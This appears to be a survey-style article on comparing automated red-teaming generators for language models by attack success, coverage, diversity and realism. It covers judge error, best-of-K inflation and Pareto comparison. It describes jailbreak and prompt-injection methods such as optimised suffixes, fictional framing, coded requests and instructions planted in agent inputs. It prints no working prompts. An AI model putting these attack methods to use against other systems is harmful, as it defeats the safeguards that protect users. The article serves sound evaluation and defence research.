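# Comparing automated red-teaming methods on several objectives at once

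## What a red-team generator produces and what a comparison is for

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before someone else does. When the system is a language model, the attack is usually a piece of text, such as a question, a request or a document with a hidden instruction, and the failure is a reply or an action that the developer wanted to rule out. At first people wrote these attacks by hand. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* that the cost of human annotators limits the number and variety of tests. They cited Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after users provoked it into sending racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but missed that one. Perez, Huang and colleagues instead had one language model write questions for another,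 a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and the questions drew tens of thousands of offensive replies.

Large AI companies now use automated red teaming when developing their models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained only to attack other models and kept separate from the ones the company releases. In one test, GPT‑Red and human red-teamers each tried to plant instructions in material that GPT-5.1 would read while it worked (prompt injection). GPT‑Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%.

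An automated method that produces such inputs is a generator, and the model or system under test is its target. Many generators exist, and the obvious question is which is best. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran 18 red-teaming methods against 33 models. They found that every method did badly against at least one model, and that no model held up against all the methods. They measured only how often attacks succeed, and it is harder to say which generator is best when they are compared on more than one measure.

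### One run from start to finish

A red-teaming run begins by defining what counts as failure. HarmBench lists 510 specific behaviours, from cybercrime to copyright violation, and the generator has to elicit each one. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from policies that each describe a whole class of unsafe content, and the generator may look for any violation. Its policies are the 14 hazard categories of Llama Guard, a safety classifier.

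The generator then writes attacks, the target answers them, and a judge decides which answers are failures. The judge can be a person, a classifier or another language model. Some generators write all their attacks in one batch. Others revise their attacks based on the target's answer or the judge's verdict. The run ends when the generator has used up its budget of queries, computing time or money. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also lets a run stop once new attacks add little to the range of failures found.

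Jailbreak-Zero, for example, has a budget of 10,000 prompts for each policy in each language, and its simplest version writes them in a single step. Because querying a large commercial model that often is rarely practical, a smaller open model stands in for the target and answers each prompt five times. A prompt counts as a success only if the judge finds all five answers unsafe. Hu and colleagues also drop any prompt whose wording is too close to that of an earlier success.

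A red-teaming run produces a set of attacks, each with the target model's answers and the judge's verdict. One summary of this set is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals or of attempts that the judge counts as successful. Without deduplication, ten thousand copies of one working prompt would have the same ASR as ten thousand unrelated working prompts.

### Families of generator

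The simplest generator is a general-purpose language model prompted to write test prompts, with no extra training. Reinforcement learning trains the generator by rewarding it each time the target fails. Evolutionary search alters earlier attacks, keeps the variants that do better and repeats. Archive methods store attacks in a grid with one cell for each combination of categories, and keep only the best attack so far in each cell. These methods overlap. For example, *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses evolutionary search to fill a 100-cell archive built from ten risk categories and ten attack styles.

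A generator's family affects both how often its attacks succeed and how varied they are. When Perez and colleagues prompted a model for questions, 3.7% of the half-million it wrote drew offensive replies. Their strongest reinforcement-learning generator drew them with more than 40% of its questions, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) explain this difference in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. A generator in training overfits to its reward and repeats whatever earned it, while a model that only follows a prompt has no reward to overfit to, so its attacks stay varied but mostly fail.

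### Four objectives

Attack success is how often the attacks work. Coverage is the share of failure categories on a fixed list in which the generator finds successful attacks. Diversity is how much its successful attacks differ from one another, and realism is how closely the attacks resemble the inputs the target would receive in real use. Most authors report only attack success.

Coverage and diversity are easy to confuse. A generator that broke a model under all 14 policies with the same sentence, changing only the topic, would have full coverage but very little diversity. If it instead found 300 very different ways to cause one kind of failure, its attacks would be diverse but cover only one category. The categories also vary between papers. Jailbreak-Zero uses kinds of harm, whereas *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses ways of constructing a prompt injection.

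Realism matters because some effective attacks look like nothing a person would write. Perez and colleagues wanted well-formed language in their tests because strings of nonsense characters are poor evidence of the failures users may encounter.

Improving a generator on one objective often makes it worse on another. A generator can raise its success rate by relying on one strong strategy, which reduces diversity, or by using unreadable text, which reduces realism. Tava (2026) observed the first trade-off in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. Tava trained a generator and its target against each other, rewarded the generator only for success, and measured after each update how far apart its attacks on the same goal were. After 24 updates, the spread in three separate runs had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of its starting value, while success on the first attempt against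 the original target had risen by 81, 58 and 77 percentage points.

That result comes from one pair of fairly small models, evaluated on 26 attack goals, so the size of the loss may not carry over to other generators. In two of the runs, the spread first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value, then fell. A generator that is still weak can improve on several objectives at once. Hu and colleagues therefore tie the trade-off to two conditions, a fixed computing budget and targets that are becoming safer.

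Some designs try to reduce the trade-off between success rate and variety. Samvelyan and colleagues reported success rates above 90% across a grid designed to produce varied attacks. AutoPI works through every entry in a published catalogue of techniques. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, it found a working attack for more than 90% of the techniques, while no rival passed 65%, although one rival had a higher success rate.

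### Three uses that want different things

Hu and colleagues match coverage to discovering risks, diversity to safety training, and fidelity (their measure of realism) to estimating how often a product with live users would break its policies. There is evidence for each pairing, though the evidence for the last has a complication.

Someone looking for unknown failures needs breadth, and Damianakis and Psounis express the reason as an inequality. They sort attack techniques into classes and define R(c) as the target's survival rate against the best effort of an attacker confined to class c. One working technique is enough to break a target, so its robustness is the minimum of R(c) over all classes. An evaluation that tries only some classes takes the minimum over fewer values, so it can overstate the target's robustness but never understate it. The gap can be wide. They cite a test in which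 Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but only 36% when the attacker had to stay within a single class.

In safety training, developers train a model on successful attacks so that it learns to resist them. OpenAI used GPT‑Red this way on GPT-5.6 Sol, which then failed on only 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections. However, it is easier to make a model resist the generator that supplied its training data than to make it resist other attacks. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against one attack method, and it became very robust to that method and close variants but improved less against different kinds of attack. Repetitive training data can even make a model more vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which the training attacks clustered around two templates, and the success rate of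 an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7% after training.

Estimating how often real users would meet a failure is a different task, because the answer depends on what users send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries while deployed models handle billions a day. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 queries has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000, but would occur about 10,000 times in every billion. They show how to extrapolate from small tests to large deployments. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse over 90,000, their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. But the method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, which isn't true of queries from a generator designed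 to search for failures.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of predicting whether particular misbehaviours would become more or less common among ChatGPT users after a new release. The first method took a uniform sample of past conversations and had the new model write the next reply. The second used prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. Where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the first method predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases and the second in 54%, barely better than chance.

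The difficult prompts were genuine user messages, so their wording was realistic, but they failed as predictors because somebody had selected them for causing trouble. A generator with a high realism score has the same problem, because its attacks may read like user messages without matching what users send or how often they send it. Damianakis and Psounis say that their success rates do not estimate risk in real-world use. Williams and colleagues still want adversarial tests for severe failures that are too rare to show up in a sample of ordinary traffic.

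### When one result beats another

Suppose three generators have attacked the same target, with the same judge and the same budget. The figures are invented.

| Generator | Attack success rate | Categories covered, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 9 |
| B | 50% | 7 |
| C | 45% | 12 |

A does better than B on both objectives, so A dominates B in the vocabulary of multi-objective optimisation that Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003) set out in *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*. Under this rule, called Pareto dominance, one result dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In symbols, with higher scores better, a result (a₁, …, aₖ) dominates (b₁, …, bₖ) when aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one i.

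The rule does not rank A against C, because A succeeds more often and C reaches more categories. Neither is at least as good as the other on every objective, so the two results are incomparable. This is different from a tie. C is incomparable with both A and B, so if "incomparable" meant "equally good", A and B would also be equally good, but A beats B outright.

Real results resemble A and C. Damianakis and Psounis report a case from ASPIRE, another red-teaming system, in which a search that only refined attacks already known to work had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. A search that only explored had a lower success rate, 40.0%, but found 81. Perez and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that, among their main methods and a set of questions written by people, none dominated another in both difficulty and diversity.

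Measuring more objectives makes incomparable results more common. Adding an objective can't make one of two incomparable results dominate the other, but it can easily undo an existing dominance. If each objective were an independent coin toss between two generators, one of them would dominate half the time with two objectives and one time in eight with four. Trade-offs make dominance even less likely, because the generator that wins on success then tends to lose on diversity.

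If only these two scores matter, dominance is enough to decide between A and B. Choosing between A and C also requires judging how much success to give up for covering one more category, and the scores don't determine that. Zitzler and colleagues say that comparisons finer than dominance inevitably rest on assumptions about the decision maker's preferences. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020) likewise write in *The Hypervolume Indicator* that the best solution depends on the decision maker's subjective preferences. Generators with adjustable settings can each return a set of results, so comparing them means comparing sets.

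When no generator is best on everything, a ranking may hold only for teams with a particular goal. A team searching a new model for unknown failures has good reason to choose C, while a team that already knows the nine worst categories and wants as many working attacks in them as its budget allows may do better with A.

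## Measuring attack success so that two generators can be compared

In the invented table above, generator A succeeds 60% of the time and generator B 50%. Both attacked the same target with the same judge and budget, but that doesn't guarantee that the two percentages are comparable. Published success rates usually come from setups that have much less in common. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that differences in ASR often fail to support the conclusions people draw from them. They borrow from measurement theory in the social sciences, which deals with measuring things that can't be observed directly, such as how democratic a country is.

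### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues start with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. These rates matter as estimates of the survival rates in a wider population of patients, which are the estimands. If the researchers had counted two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for the other, the estimands would have differed, and a larger trial would not have made the results comparable.

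For a red-teaming run, the estimand is the probability that an attack achieves its goal. Defining that probability takes a threat model with three parts:

- The success criterion, s, settles for every request and response whether the response counts as a failure of the target. It is an ideal verdict, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a written policy.
- The goal distribution, D, is the range of harmful requests of interest and the weight each one carries.
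- The conditions, C, cover what the attacker knows, may change and may spend, including whether the attacker develops the attacks on the target itself or on another model.

With one attempt per goal, the estimand is α = P(s = 1) for a request drawn from D. If there are several attempts per goal, the evaluator also has to choose a rule for combining their outcomes into a single result for that goal.

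In practice, a test uses a judge J in place of the ideal criterion and a finite list of requests in place of the distribution, so the resulting ASR is an estimate of α.

Chouldechova and colleagues say that two attack success rates (ASRs) can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence means that the two estimands (the quantities being estimated) are worth comparing. Measurement validity means that each ASR accurately measures its estimand. Using the same set-up for both generators does not guarantee either condition if the set-up measures the wrong thing.

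A measure of attack success can be invalid if some of the requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly harmful requests, based on companies' usage policies, from a large comparison of attack methods. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A generator gets credit for "breaking" the target on such requests even if the target would have answered them without an attack.

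### How many attempts count as one

The clearest failure of conceptual coherence in their paper concerns two methods tested on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Huang and colleagues, who had introduced one of the methods, Generation Exploitation, reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.89 for it and 0.31 for the other, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG uses an optimiser to search for text to add to a request.

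The two rates measure different things. GCG got one response per request, after its search had finished. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge ruled only on that one. Generation Exploitation's 0.89 is therefore roughly the chance that at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while GCG's 0.31 is the chance that a single response does.

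If each attempt on a goal succeeds independently with probability p, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(success within K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, the probability of at least one success is 0.98. An attack that fails 99 times in 100 therefore looks almost certain to succeed when it gets 392 tries and the result is reported as a single number.

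Repeating a request unaltered helps show how much a sophisticated attack adds. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with the 160 requests mentioned above on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat. The original comparison had reported a success rate of 0.31 for this model when it answered each request once. When they sampled 50 responses per request at a high temperature (the setting for how random the output is), the success rate reached 0.83. In the original comparison, the best attack scored 0.88 on the same model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others scored below 0.6. The judges were not identical, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not exactly comparable. Part of the 0.83 probably comes from requests that were never very harmful.

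*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) later tested requests that are harder to excuse, putting 50 from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful instructions, to Llama 2 7B. None of the three judges found a success when the model answered each request once. The researchers then sampled 100 responses per request at an ordinary temperature. The strictest of the three judges on these responses, a language model that scored how specific and convincing each one was, found at least one success for 50% of the requests. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. Because resampling alone can succeed this often, a generator that gets K attempts should have to beat K plain repetitions of the request.

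The formula correctly converts a single-attempt rate into a rate for 50 attempts only if every goal is equally hard, so it can't always make two published rates comparable. Suppose two generators both succeed on 10% of single attempts. One has a 10% chance on every goal, and the other always succeeds on a tenth of the goals and never on the rest. After 50 attempts, the first has succeeded on 99.5% of goals and the second still on only 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they varied the temperature. The average single-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 over most of the range, but the best-of-49 rate climbed, because at higher temperatures more requests had a small chance of success instead of practically none.

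Which of two generators has the higher success rate can depend on how many attempts each is allowed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attack methods on GPT-4.1-mini. One had the lower success rate after one attempt but the higher rate by the fifteenth. They model the spread of success probabilities across goals with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under this model, when N is large, the share of goals still unbroken after N attempts shrinks in proportion to N^(−a), where a small *a* means that many goals have success probabilities close to zero. If *a* is 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts halve the unbroken share. From 100 attempts per goal, they predicted success at 1,000 attempts with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared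 with about 12 points for a simple baseline. The model assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't describe generators that learn from each refusal.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attack methods reversed when both were limited to the same number of responses. Against the open model Vicuna, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request first scored 64%, and a method that wraps the request in a fictional scene scored 32%. The rewriting method had five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while the fictional scene got a single response. With five candidate responses each, the fictional scene scored 66% and rewriting 16%. This limit also left the rewriting method with one starting point instead of five, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change in scores. Giving both methods the same number of responses also doesn't equalize their compute,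 since the rewriting method also calls a model to rephrase and check its prompts.

Repeating a prompt can also make success harder. Jailbreak-Zero requires five unsafe answers out of five, and a prompt that draws an unsafe answer half the time meets that requirement with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The same prompt would pass an "at least one of five" rule about 97% of the time.

### What the judge's mistakes do to the rate

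Even when two generators have the same estimand, the judge's errors can make the reported success rates differ from the true ones. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it labels as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes.

There are two ways for a response to end up in the success column. It can be a real success that the judge recognised, which happens with probability TPR × α, or a failed attack that the judge mislabelled, which happens with probability FPR × (1 − α). With one attempt per goal, the expected success rate is the sum:

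E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the formula with one judge and two targets. For both targets, attacks truly succeed half the time and the judge labels 80% of responses correctly. The TPR and FPR below follow from their other figures.

| | True success rate | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
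| Target 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The second target looks considerably weaker, though the two are equally vulnerable. Reporting that the judge is 80% accurate on both would not reveal the problem, because accuracy counts false positives and false negatives together, and these push the ASR in opposite directions.

A judge's error rate can differ between target models because models fail and refuse in different styles. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that judges often mistook one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer but rarely made this mistake with other models.

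The same thing happens when comparing generators on a single target, because different kinds of attack draw different kinds of response. Attacks that append strings of nonsense may confuse the target into rambling, which some judges count as compliance. The most extreme case in Nguyen and colleagues' study is an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Averaged over three models, it scored 96.0% and ranked first of eight methods with a judge that only checks for refusal phrases, but scored 2.7% and ranked last with the judge that scored how specific and convincing each response was. Of 50 final responses they read from this attack, 31 merely translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

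A generator can also use the judge's verdicts during its search, and may then find responses that the judge mislabels, even if no one intended this. Repeating an attack can also produce false successes. If a judge wrongly passes a share f of failed attempts, and its mistakes are independent, K failed attempts produce at least one false success with probability 1 − (1 − f)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with f = 1% and K = 50, an attack that never works would have a reported ASR of 39.5%.

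### How accurate judges are

Two recent studies seem to disagree about how large these errors are. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges with human labels on two datasets. The best, JADES, breaks each request into sub-questions and scores the response on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of responses in one dataset and 95.2% in the other, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. Even the weakest judges agreed with the labels on more than 80% of responses in the second dataset. JailbreakBench's judge agreed on 85.5% of them, but the human labellers agreed with only 64.7% of the successes it reported.

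*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges do little better than chance, based on more than 6,600 human labels across different attacks and targets. On responses to unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B as the target and up to 58% with Gemma-27B.

The two results can both be true, because the responses were different. In the second study, people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and left the borderline cases. The near-chance figure is therefore a poor guide to a judge's accuracy over a whole run. It is more relevant to best-of-K results, where one flagged response counts as a success. In one comparison in that study, the attack with the highest raw ASR was a best-of-N method, which samples many randomly altered copies of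 a request. It came last once the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people confirmed. They advise collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first.

A judge that is accurate enough for single responses may not be accurate enough for the best of 50. Even Mu's best figures include a false positive rate of 3.9%, at which 50 independent failed attempts would yield at least one false success 86% of the time. In practice the chance would usually be lower, because the judge's mistakes on the same goal are unlikely to be independent and Mu measured the rate on a dataset without refusals.

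### Correcting for the judge

If the error rates are known, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and have used it since the 1970s to correct for imperfect diagnostic tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and estimates the two error rates from a sample that people have labelled. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the estimator requires a judge that does better than guessing, meaning that TPR is larger than FPR. In the example above, the estimator gives the correct rate for both targets: (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50 for the first and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50 for the second.

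Labelling is expensive, but each generator needs its own labelled sample, at least until somebody has shown that the judge has the same error rates on both generators' outputs. Applying the first target's error rates to the second gives (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.73, which widens the gap between two equally weak targets from 14 points uncorrected to 23. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this is a general danger. Any mismatch in the error rates is divided by TPR − FPR, so the resulting error grows as the judge gets worse. In a test on biology exam questions, one judge's TPR − FPR was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's, and sharing error rates produced a confident estimate that the better model was the worse one. Fiedler studied right and wrong exam answers, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks.

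### Eight judges on the same responses

We have so far taken the success criterion as given, but researchers often don't state one. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge model. The field also emphasizes success over other objectives, with ASR appearing in 86.8% of the papers, a measure of attack diversity in 14.5% and a measure of text quality in 11.8%.

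Wan and colleagues then tested how the choice of judge alone affects the results. They ran GCG with all 520 AdvBench requests against two Llama models and gave the resulting 1,040 responses to each of eight judges taken from the reviewed papers: a list of refusal phrases, three classifiers, and GPT-4o with each of four prompts. One of the researchers labelled every response by hand under a written rule. By those labels, GCG succeeded on 4.2% of requests against Llama-2 and 5.0% against Llama-3, a difference that chance could easily produce.

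Six of the eight judges also put the two models within a point of each other. The other two did not:

| Judge | ASR on Llama-2 | ASR on Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A paper could have concluded that Llama-3 is the safer model if it used the HarmBench classifier, or the less safe one if it used OpenAI Moderation. Only the difference under OpenAI Moderation was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

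The counts behind these figures show unequal error rates in real data. The HarmBench classifier recognised 17 of the 22 successes that the human annotator found on Llama-2 (77%), but only 10 of the 26 on Llama-3 (38%). Of the 16 it missed on Llama-3, 14 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation made the opposite error, flagging 34 Llama-3 responses that the annotator had counted as failures. Of these, 32 contained refusal phrases, and many were refusals to help make bombs or other weapons. That classifier receives only the response, and a mention of a bomb was apparently enough for it to flag a refusal.

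Some disagreements between judges come from different criteria rather than mistakes. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 once produced an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two of the judges flagged it for violence and two others treated it as parody. Whether it counts as a success depends on whether the criterion is that the model complied or that the output could plausibly hurt someone. Judges that apply different criteria have different estimands, so better accuracy won't fix this failure of conceptual coherence. The cutoff also matters. With one of the GPT-4o prompts, which used a harm score from 1 to 5, the ASR was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3% when only 5s counted, as in some papers.

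The human labels come from a single annotator, and Wan and colleagues treat them as one explicit reference point. They also ran a second attack, which disables refusal inside the model. All eight judges scored it far above GCG. The gap varied from 58 to 91 points, but any of the judges would have ranked the two attacks correctly. The choice of judge is most likely to produce a wrong ranking when two generators have similar success rates.

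### One generator, many success rates

Most generators have adjustable settings, and a paper that introduces a new one often compares it with a single configuration of each older method. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ask for three figures instead: the success rate of the best configuration, the mean over all the configurations tested, and the share of goals that at least one configuration achieves. They define two measures from these. The variant sensitivity measure is

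VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR,

which is 0 if all configurations do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of them works. Union coverage is

UC = |⋃ S(v)| / |P|,

where S(v) is the set of goals that configuration v achieves, the union runs over all the configurations tested, and P is the full set of goals. In spite of its name, this is a measure of success on individual goals and differs from coverage of failure categories.

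They tested two attack methods on 100 HarmBench requests. PAIR, in which one language model keeps revising prompts for another, has three published templates, and they ran each for one, two and three rounds. Bijection learning, which teaches the target a code and then sends the request in it, had 36 configurations. The results for the open model Mistral-7B were:

| Method | Configurations | Best | Mean | Union | VSM |
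|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 88% | 0.425 |
| Bijection learning | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 100% | 0.803 |

The best configuration of bijection learning failed on 19 of the 100 requests, but each of those 19 succeeded under at least one other configuration. A developer who fixed only what the best configuration exposed would leave the model vulnerable to those 19.

Both measures depend heavily on which configurations are included. For bijection learning, 30 of the 36 configurations used settings at which the attack seldom works. Keeping only the six at the most favourable code setting raises the mean to 65.7% and cuts the VSM from 0.80 to 0.19, while the best result stays at 81%. For PAIR, dropping the one-round and two-round runs lowers the VSM from 0.43 to 0.14. Testing a generator at settings that nobody would choose can therefore make it look erratic. Maple and colleagues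 ask for a full list of the configurations tested, which at least lets readers see whether such settings were included.

The union has the same problem as the 392 responses discussed earlier. A goal tested against 36 configurations gets 36 attempts, and the judge has 36 chances to make a false positive. Some of the gap between 81% and 100% may therefore come from repetition alone. To measure how much the configurations complement one another, one would compare their union with the best configuration run 36 times. The union is a fair estimate for an attacker who will try every configuration, but it should not be compared with another generator's result from a single setting.

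### What two success rates must have in common

Errors in measuring success can change whether one generator Pareto-dominates another. In the invented table, A dominates B because it covers more categories and has a higher success rate, 60% against B's 50%. Suppose the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on A's attacks, and 0.76 and 0.16 on B's. The corrected success rates are then 50% for A and 57% for B. A still covers more categories, if those counts are right, but B now succeeds more often, so neither dominates the other. False positives that look like new kinds of failure can also distort the category counts.

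For a fair comparison of two generators, both runs need the same written criterion of success, the same goals, and the same version of the target with the same system prompt and sampling settings. The attackers also need the same access to the target. If only one generator developed its attacks on the goals used in the test, it has an advantage unrelated to its quality. Both generators also need similar amounts of tuning, since the best of 36 configurations for one will tend to beat the only configuration tried for the other.

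The two generators must also have the same number of attempts per goal, the same stopping rule and the same rule for deciding whether a set of attempts counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a baseline that runs the unaltered requests with the same number of attempts. They also recommend counting calls to helper models and any other computation separately, because a limit on target responses doesn't cover them.

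The same judge should score saved responses from both generators, and where possible it should be one that neither generator used in its search. People should then label a sample of each generator's responses, including some that the judge rejected, to estimate the judge's false positive and false negative rates for each generator. For best-of-K results, this check has to cover the final verdict on each goal as well as single responses. If the gap between the generators is small, scoring the responses with a second judge that uses the same criterion is an easy way to check whether the ranking holds, and repeated runs are needed to tell a real gap from chance.

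Budgets are the hardest of these to equalise, because generators spend them on different things. Plotting success against the number of attempts, and again against total cost, avoids picking one budget in advance. If one generator's curve lies above the other's throughout, that generator has the higher success rate at every budget tested. If the curves cross, as they did in Feng and colleagues' test, which generator does better depends on how many attempts the attacker can make.

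## Measuring coverage and diversity

Equal budgets and an accurate judge are enough to compare how often two generators succeed. To compare their coverage and diversity, a researcher also has to decide what counts as covering a category and what makes two attacks different. In the invented table, generator C covers 12 of the 14 categories and generator A covers 9, but a different rule for covering a category could close or reverse that gap.

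### Coverage of a fixed list

Hu and colleagues count a category as covered only if the generator finds many successes in it. For P policies and L languages, let x(p, l) be the number of distinct successful prompts for policy p in language l. Then

Coverage = (1 / PL) × Σ [x(p, l) > N],

where the sum runs over every pair of policy and language, and the bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. With N at 1,000 and a budget of 10,000 prompts, a policy counts as covered when more than 10% of its prompts succeed.

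There are 14 policies, so a test in one language has only 15 possible coverage scores, about 7 percentage points apart. A generator moves up a whole step if its success rate on one policy rises from 9.9% to 10.1%, but its score doesn't change if that rate rises from 11% to 60%. Because the steps are so coarse, Hu and colleagues also report the average success rate.

Damianakis and Psounis set the threshold at a single success. Their list is PIAtlas, the taxonomy of injection techniques that AutoPI works through. It has six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, and they measure coverage at each level. They ran AutoPI and three other methods on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks for AI agents, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. AutoPI and two of the others, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill, covered all six classes, but AutoPI covered 78 sub-techniques,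 PIMiner 48 and Climbing the Hill 38.

A threshold of one success suits a search for unknown failures, where a single confirmed case is useful, but it lets one mistake by the judge make a category count as covered. A 10% threshold is much less vulnerable to such mistakes, but it excludes every failure that the generator finds only rarely.

### Archives

Archive methods such as Rainbow Teaming have a coverage measure built in, since anyone can count the cells of the grid that hold a working attack. The QD-score (short for quality-diversity) also takes account of how good those attacks are. If q(c) is the quality of the best attack in cell c, for example the share of repeated tries on which it works, then

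QD-score = Σ q(c), summed over all filled cells.

It helps to report the number of filled cells alongside the QD-score, because fifty cells with a quality of 0.9 and ninety cells with a quality of 0.5 both give a score of 45. Both measures count one attack per cell, so a cell with a thousand unrelated working attacks adds no more than a cell with one.

The size of the grid also limits what a count can show. In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) cross nine kinds of risk with twelve attack strategies to get 108 cells. They divide each cell into ten more by the stage of the attack and the file it targets, for 1,080 combinations. The benchmark they built from the results holds 330 attacks, so it could fill less than a third of these combinations. They also use the grid to steer the search, giving the generator a record of how many attacks each combination already has, because they say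 a generator otherwise tends to keep to a few familiar pairs of risk and strategy.

### Counting topics

Diversity measures don't require a list of categories. Hu and colleagues count the topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts for each policy and language. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN groups prompts within a distance ε of one another. The diversity score is the average number of clusters per policy and language.

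The count depends on ε, because a large value merges everything into one cluster and a small one leaves most prompts in clusters of their own. Hu and colleagues chose 0.3 and tested other values on two versions of their generator. The counts changed, but the version trained for diversity had more topics at every value they tried. Topic counts computed with the same embedding model and ε can therefore rank generators, but a count of 321 does not mean a generator found 321 kinds of failure.

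Catalogues of jailbreak tactics can vary widely in granularity. WildTeaming sorted tactics from real conversations into 500 clusters and used them to write new attacks. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) later replaced the 500 clusters with 20 short descriptions of features. On GPT-4o, attacks written from the 20 features succeeded on 71.1% of requests, against 69.2% for the 500 clusters, and were about as similar to one another (0.530 for the features, 0.522 for the clusters).

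Attacks can also differ in ways other than topic. When diversity is measured by counting topics, a generator that applies the same trick to 300 subjects may score far higher than one that finds ten unrelated tricks for a single subject.

### Wording and distance

Some measures compare attacks directly and skip the clustering. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's short word sequences also appear in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each attack against all the others and takes the average:

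Self-BLEU = (1/n) × Σ BLEU(aᵢ, all aⱼ with j ≠ i).

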